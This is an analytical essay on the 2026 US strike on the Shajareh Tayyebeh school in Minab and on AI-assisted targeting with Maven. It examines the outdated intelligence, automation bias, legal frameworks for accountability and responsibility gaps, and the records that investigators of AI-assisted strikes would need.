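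On the first day of the war, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the two-storey school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. The building had once been part of the base, but a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

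Reports of the death toll differ. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* says Iranian state media reported 182 people killed, 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian officials had earlier given a total of at least 175. Livingstone attributes a total of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials, so some reports use 168 for all the dead and others for the children alone. A September Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

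The missiles hit the building that the planners had chosen, but it was a school that the record still wrongly described as a military site. According to the preliminary inquiry described by The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, had passed the record to Central Command, and officers there used it to set the coordinates.

Satellite pictures had shown for years that the building had changed. The watchtowers near it were gone, three public entrances had opened, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. A commercial image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that without updating the database, according to The Decoder.

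The same article cites a report that the targeting officers used imagery about seven years old. If so, the imagery's age would be only part of the explanation. The pitch was already visible in 2018, so a picture taken in 2019 should also show it. The picture may have been too unclear, or nobody may have looked closely.

Analysts had another chance to check the school's record in the last days before the war. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and they could not update every record in time. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), they began with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites such as the school largely unverified. This order made sense if the aim was to hit missile launchers before they fired. But it left the oldest assumptions about buildings in place,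 even though civilians can move into a building without analysts in Florida noticing.

The databases warned users that some records were out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school, for what two anonymous sources called "expediency". Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists, which had shrunk from ten people to one, never looked at the site.

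The Pentagon has not published its findings. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and the command has kept it since. In October Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Commanders did not ask the DIA for the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One American official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Most of what outsiders know about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame.

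UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

### What AI had to do with it

Early accounts largely attributed the strike to people rather than software. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and that it looked like a familiar kind of human error. Sources who spoke to Semafor also blamed people. Claude, the language model then used with Maven, helped officers identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

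AI has a larger role in the September account. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know where that expectation came from. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

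These accounts are compatible if Maven worked as its makers intended but its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. That would be a form of automation bias in which people treat the absence of a warning as approval. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the report that the databases did contain warnings. The warnings may never have reached the Maven screens that junior staff were using, or those staff may have assumed that anyone senior enough to approve a target had dealt with the warnings.

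Software also made the list faster to compile. With Maven, staff did in several minutes work that used to take them hours, including assessing how each target served the operation's aims. Commanders can ask the system for targets of a given type and have it rank them by importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The school's record went into Maven with many others and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. No public account establishes whether a program or a person moved it up the list, but either would have been relying on the same wrong label.

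The hours saved could have gone into checking targets, but the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening strike had already shortened the time for finalising them. Someone assembling a list by hand over several hours might also have opened the file on the school and wondered about the pitch, though earlier reviewers had the same chance and missed it.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. To catch a case like Minab, it would need access to the tool that held the 2019 note.

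### Whether better checking would have saved the school

Reviewing the same folder for longer would probably have changed little. The folder listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so a lawyer who spent an hour on it instead of a minute would still have reasoned correctly from a false premise. A similar problem arose long before AI-assisted targeting. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as an arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

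A recent photograph would have been much more likely to expose the error. If an analyst needs five minutes to compare a current image of a site with its description, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or one working day for ten or eleven analysts. A wall between the building and the base, with public entrances on the other side, should have prompted a question, although a football pitch alone might not have, since military bases often have them too. The school operated openly, so a search of public sources might have identified it. Intelligence officers are already supposed to check old DIA records against new imagery.

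The specialists in civilian harm might also have asked the question. Such teams make sure that targets are military and help compile the no-strike lists, according to Michigan Public (2026). The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were unsure whether such a review would have been enough. Reviewing the first day's list would also have taken one person 42 days, at 20 minutes per target and eight hours a day. The full team of ten would have needed four or five days.

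The simplest remedy would have been to act on what people already knew. An analyst had spotted the school seven years earlier, and the databases had marked old records as doubtful. If such a warning had blocked a target until somebody cleared it, commanders could still have gone ahead, but only by clearing each warning individually. Most of the doubtful sites could not move, so the staff could have left them for the second or third day. The argument against waiting is that the campaign was meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That is a strong reason to hit launchers and command posts at once, but a weak reason to hit a building whose use nobody had confirmed in years.

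### Which checks gave way

In Gaza, if the officers' account is right, the army shortened reviews to a few seconds and approved a whole class of targets based on one sample. Sampling is a reasonable way to decide which cases don't need individual attention, but the army went ahead even though one name in ten in this sample was wrong. It could have added reviewers but apparently chose not to.

In Iran, the clearest change was that analysts re-checked mobile targets but let many fixed ones through on old information. Reviews may also have become shorter, but the reported drop from hours to minutes refers to preparing target lists, and nobody has published a review time for any American strike in the war. The command later refilled a handful of its civilian-harm posts, which added a few reviewers. There is little sign in either campaign that targets had to wait for a reviewer. The fall from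 1,000 strikes on the first day to an average of 342 could reflect a queue for approval, but it could equally reflect a shortage of aircraft or remaining targets.

Without the number of refusals, we cannot tell whether American reviewers stopped many bad targets. Review made a large difference if the software proposed 20,000 targets and people rejected 7,000, but it was close to a formality if the software proposed 13,010 and people rejected 10. The error rate is also unknown, and 1% of 13,000 targets would be 130 mistakes. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the UN mission examined two American strikes, the one at Minab and another at Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission chose them because so many civilians died, so they don't show how often the other strikes hit wrong targets. A missile that hits an empty warehouse wrongly listed as an arsenal attracts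 no investigators.

The US military could answer some of this without a new study. Maven already tracks each target from stage to stage, so it probably records when a target arrived for approval and when an officer passed it on.

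## Who answers for an AI-assisted decision

Maven's records might show that an officer spent 45 seconds on a target, but not whether the officer needed longer or who was at fault if the strike hit the wrong building. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the countries that have joined the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agree that people must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. That rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle which person is responsible, or for what.

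### Five kinds of accountability

A person who orders or carries out an unlawful strike can face trial for a war crime, but prosecutors have to prove what that person knew and intended. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, it is a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or to launch an attack knowing that the harm will be clearly excessive. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, though not mere carelessness, so an officer who sees a serious risk of hitting civilians and goes ahead anyway may be guilty.

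Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute applies this "should have known" standard to military commanders. Additional Protocol I is a little narrower because it requires that the commander had information pointing to the crime. Both require that a subordinate committed a crime. Software can't commit a crime, and a reviewer who honestly mistakes a shelter for an arsenal hasn't committed one, so command responsibility often doesn't apply after a mistaken strike.

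State responsibility does not depend on what any individual was thinking. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the conduct of a state organ, such as a military command, counts as the state's own conduct, whoever or whatever carried out the attack. The state is responsible if the attack also broke a rule, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. UN investigators found that the United States had broken this duty at Minab. A state that breaks such a rule owes reparation, usually money or an apology.

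Military discipline covers ordinary carelessness. US military law punishes service members who neglect a duty they knew or reasonably should have known about, and a superior can reprimand an officer or remove the officer from command without a trial. After the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital.

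Political answerability requires no proof of knowledge or intent, so a minister can lose office over a strike he or she had never heard of. But legislators and voters need information, and in the Iran war they had little. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that even the responsible committees were poorly informed. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target and whether a person had checked, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026).

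### A strike on the old boatyard

Suppose the port headquarters bombs a shed in an old boatyard and kills 19 people sleeping there. The shed had once been a rocket store, and an old intelligence record still described it as one. In the spring, a charity had turned it into a night shelter for families who had lost their homes near the docks, and lorries brought them in every evening.

| Person | What this person knew | What this person could do |
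|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Software had labelled the lorries as military, and on the night video they looked it | Ask for a daytime picture |
| Reviewer | The coordinates were correct and not on the no-strike list | Send the case back, but with 45 seconds to find a reason |
| Lawyer | The folder described a rocket store with no civilians nearby | Advise against the strike |
| Commander | The analyst, the reviewer and the lawyer had all passed the target | Stop the strike |
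| Software supplier | Last week's update had stopped some headquarters from receiving new no-strike entries | Repair the fault and warn users, but not see or stop a strike |
| Data owner, the office that keeps the no-strike list | The charity had reported the shelter, and the office had entered it on the list | Check that the entry had arrived, but without knowing that anyone was planning a strike |

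The data owner knew about the shelter and the supplier knew about the fault, but only the commander could stop the strike, and the commander knew only what the folder contained.

Probably nobody here committed a war crime, because everyone who handled the target believed it was used to store rockets. Without a crime by a subordinate, there is no command responsibility either. The state may well be responsible, since a daytime picture was feasible and would have shown children. The analyst could face discipline for not requesting that picture. The supplier's staff are civilians, so they would most likely face consequences under the contract or in an ordinary court.

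Small changes to the facts would alter this. If the commander had noticed washing lines on the video and approved the strike anyway, a prosecutor could argue recklessness. If the supplier had sent a warning about the update and nobody at the port had read it, most of the supplier's fault would pass to the headquarters.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much an AI supplier knows or controls. In its court fight with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that AI developers keep "privileged access" to their models after delivery because the models need constant tuning. *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* (Batt, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed that it could alter them. A supplier has more to answer for if it can change a model during a war. Contracts could settle who must report and repair a fault, but Senator Warren (2026) complained in a letter to Hegseth that the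 Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms of the agreements it had announced with eight AI companies for its classified systems.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can control or at least predict. A machine that learns may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and then nobody deserves the blame.

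Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if such a weapon chose to kill civilians, its programmers could not have foreseen the choice, the officer who sent it would not have made it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical. In evidence to an Irish parliamentary committee, the Harvard law lecturer Bonnie Docherty argued that it would be hard to hold operators or companies accountable for "a machine they cannot understand", according to the Irish Examiner's *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'*.

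Sparrow's argument does not fit the boatyard, because an officer decided to bomb it. Matthias's argument fits in part, because nobody at the port could have predicted which lorries the software would mislabel, though everyone could have predicted that it would mislabel some. An officer who knows that a tool is wrong one time in twenty can still decide when to use it and what else to check.

The usual reply is that commanders who choose to rely on a system answer for that choice, just as they would for trusting an informant. The Pentagon takes much the same view. An official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

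The reply works well for a general who could have used another method or allowed more time, but less well for a captain whose superiors picked the software and set the pace. Those superiors then bear more of the responsibility. Answering for a risky choice is also less serious than answering for 19 deaths, and if relying on the software was reasonable, the families may be left with nobody to blame. That could happen with paper maps too, but software makes it more likely when it adds people to the chain who can each reasonably assume that somebody else has checked.

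*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), a fiercely critical paper, argues that splitting responsibility among designers, data engineers, officers and politicians becomes a way to evade it. The same thing happened at the boatyard, although no one there wanted to evade responsibility.

In 2019, M. C. Elish described how blame tends to fall on the human operator, who becomes a "moral crumple zone" protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's cases included the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, where operators took much of the blame for failures of systems they only partly controlled.

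Elish's account was not about targeting, but it fits decision support better than Sparrow's argument does. The reviewer's name is on the boatyard approval, and an inquiry can find it in a minute. Finding out why a list stopped updating takes weeks and may embarrass more senior people. Still, Elish described how blame tends to fall, and a reviewer who ignored a clear warning deserves some of it.

The philosopher Jannik Zeiser argued in 2024 that when software supports a decision, it can be hard to tell whose values the decision reflects. Say the software put the boatyard at the top of the list because a programmer had given rocket stores nine points out of ten for importance. The commander who accepted the ranking is responsible for the order to strike but may never have thought about that score. The remedy in this case is fairly simple, because the commander can set the points instead.

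### What a commander must know

The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway. He had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, and the tribunal found that he had grounds to think so. This rule protects a commander who is misled by a convincing target folder, but not one who avoids finding out whether it is accurate.

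Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into the Minab strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. Lyngaas adds that commanders or their advisers must know where the intelligence comes from, whether or not AI helped compile it.

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, shows how hard it can be to answer for an AI-assisted decision. At 02:47 a commander receives a recommendation to strike one of seven listed targets. An ally supplied the AI model, and the ally's analysts, whom the commander has never met, have studied the target for 16 hours. The software gives a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for six months afterwards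 because no published Australian doctrine had set a standard for such a decision.

The 0.94 is of little use until somebody explains what it measures. It might be the software's confidence that the object is a lorry, or that the lorry carries rockets, but it is not the probability that the strike is lawful. Even if it meant a 94% chance of having the right target, seven targets with that score would carry a 35% chance that at least one was wrong, assuming the errors were independent.

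The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff had not standardised the level of confidence required in intelligence before an approving officer can treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff objected that it had been asked only to standardise the terminology.

To rely on a model reasonably, commanders probably need to know what the software was searching for, how often it is wrong in this kind of terrain, how old its data is, and what a person has confirmed from another source. They don't need to understand the model's mathematics, just as they don't need to understand the electronics of a radar. They can learn the error rates before the shift starts and use the ninety seconds for the target itself.

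The Cove suggests five questions for the legal officer:

- Can we tell that the target is lawful from evidence that does not depend on the AI?
- Is the expected civilian harm proportionate?
- Where did the data come from, and are there any warnings about it?
- Do Australia's own rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever the ally's rules are?
- What would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

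A legal officer with thirty seconds has six seconds for each question. That is long enough to pass on an answer but not to find one, so an unanswered question would have to count as a reason to wait. The article reminds commanders that they can say no. It bases its proposals on the treaty provisions about command responsibility, which concern crimes committed by others, but a commander who personally approves a strike answers first for that decision.

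Witnesses raised the same doubts in Washington on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body in the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, said that an approval button does not prove that a person is in control. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses thought human approval might not be enough. A recorded approval does not show whether the officer feared a reprimand for refusing.

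Requiring a commander's approval can make the commander look guiltier than he or she is. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (2023) imagines a commander in front of a button marked "approve fire order". A chatbot has reported that none of the nearby buildings is civilian, but that this hasn't been confirmed, and the target is about to disappear. If the commander presses the button and civilians die, the message will be evidence that the commander knew of the doubt, and the supplier can point out that its software gave a warning. But the commander may have been unable to resolve the doubt without letting the target go.

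In July 2026, three members of the House proposed a more definite duty. Their bill would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The boatyard might have passed even this test, because the old record of the rocket store did not come from AI. The rule would also need to limit how old the source can be.

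### What investigators need

By the time an investigator starts work on the boatyard strike, the map may show newer data and the supplier may have replaced the software. The headquarters therefore has to save the evidence when it makes the decision.

| Record | What it could show about the boatyard |
|---|---|
| Data as it stood that night, with dates and owners | Whether the shelter was missing from the port's no-strike list, and since when |
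| Software version and settings | Whether the port was using the faulty update, and how the software ranked the shed |
| Who reviewed the target, and for how long | Whether the reviewer opened the video, and how many other cases were waiting |
| Changes | Whether anyone altered the label, the coordinates or the estimate of civilian harm |
| Reasons | Why the reviewer thought the lorries were military, and whether anyone had refused the target before |

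When asked about reports that AI-assisted strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not even determine whether anyone had used AI, according to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026).

The software version matters because one system can contain several companies' models, and an officer's note that "Maven recommended it" would not identify which model had made a mistake. Claude worked with Maven during the war in Iran. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a court declaration in which the Pentagon's AI chief swore that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

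The time spent on a review is easy to record but can be misleading, because an officer may leave a folder open for 20 minutes without studying it. If supervisors start to punish short reviews, reviewers will learn to leave folders open. The record is more useful if it also shows which pictures the reviewer opened and whether the reviewer changed anything.

Several senators proposed bills in 2026 that would require some of these records. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill calls for documentation and audits of high-consequence uses, and Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions. But Just Security finds the bills give little guidance on what investigators would need to reconstruct a decision. Most would require records of technical failures, but few would require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on the software. Records of the boatyard case would therefore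 include the failed update but might not include the 45-second review.

Someone outside the chain of command also has to see the records. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state could keep all the evidence international law might require and show none of it to its legislature or public. Many democracies already have committees that read secret intelligence files and could read targeting logs too.

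### Fewer people to investigate

Records are of little use unless people examine them. In May 2026 the inspector general reported that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan for preventing, recording and investigating civilian harm. The objectives were made up of 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme had made real progress until February 2025, when a senior Pentagon official and the Secretary of the Army each proposed deep cuts to it. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but offices acted as though he had. They stopped holding steering committee meetings and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the law requires the Pentagon to run, lost staff and leaders. In a letter, a group of senators said civilian-harm staff at the regional and other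 major commands had been cut by more than 90% (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The Army also stopped paying for a database that was to hold reports of civilian harm in one standard form from October 2025. Testers had already found it unusable, so it might not have been ready on time even with more money. Without it, the centre lacks the tool meant for three of its nine legal duties. In the same week as the report, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). Such a database could have helped corroborate them.

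The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may be failing to comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. The Pentagon rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan, replying that it was complying and that the centre still had full-time staff. Critics consider the report too mild. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called it a "whitewash" in The Intercept, and Just Security notes concerns about the current inspector general's political independence.

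The report is not about AI, but it matters for AI-assisted strikes because investigations are slow. A team that can investigate ten strikes a month covers 10% of strikes if the force carries out 100 that month, and 1% if it carries out 1,000. Faster targeting and fewer investigators both lower the chance that anyone will examine a given mistake.

### One name on 640 decisions

Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. DiNapoli (2026) observes in *The End of the Loop* that placing people in or on the loop gives some comfort that humans are ultimately accountable. How far that comfort is justified depends on how many decisions each person is accountable for.

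The targeting officer who could process 80 targets an hour would make 640 decisions in an eight-hour shift, while one who took 20 minutes over each would make 24. If 1% of the targets are wrong and neither officer notices, the faster one would approve about six wrong targets a day and the slower one about one every four days. The slower officer would also be more likely to notice an error.

Suppose one of the fast officer's six mistakes is the boatyard and the other five are empty warehouses. By the time an investigator asks about the boatyard a month later, the officer has decided on more than 10,000 other targets and probably remembers nothing about it. According to the log, the officer spent 45 seconds on it, the same as on every other case. Punishing the officer would be punishing bad luck, because the officer treated the warehouses the same way. But if the army doesn't punish the officer,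 putting a name on the approval has made little difference.

Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy vehicles, weapons and other assets a week, and people then validate the targets, according to The Cipher Brief. Four people working full time could check 12,000 targets a week at 45 seconds each, but spending 20 minutes on each would take 100 people. Every target would have a named reviewer in both cases, but each reviewer would be responsible for 3,000 targets a week on the smaller team and 120 on the larger one.

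Reviewers who have only 45 seconds per target can still be held responsible for ignoring a warning or inventing a reason for a decision, but they can't fairly be blamed for the lack of time. A more senior officer decided how many reviewers to employ and how many targets to send them, often months earlier and far from the war. The target folder rarely names that officer. If headquarters recorded the name and the hourly caseload, an investigator could question the reviewer about the decision and the senior officer about the time allowed for it.
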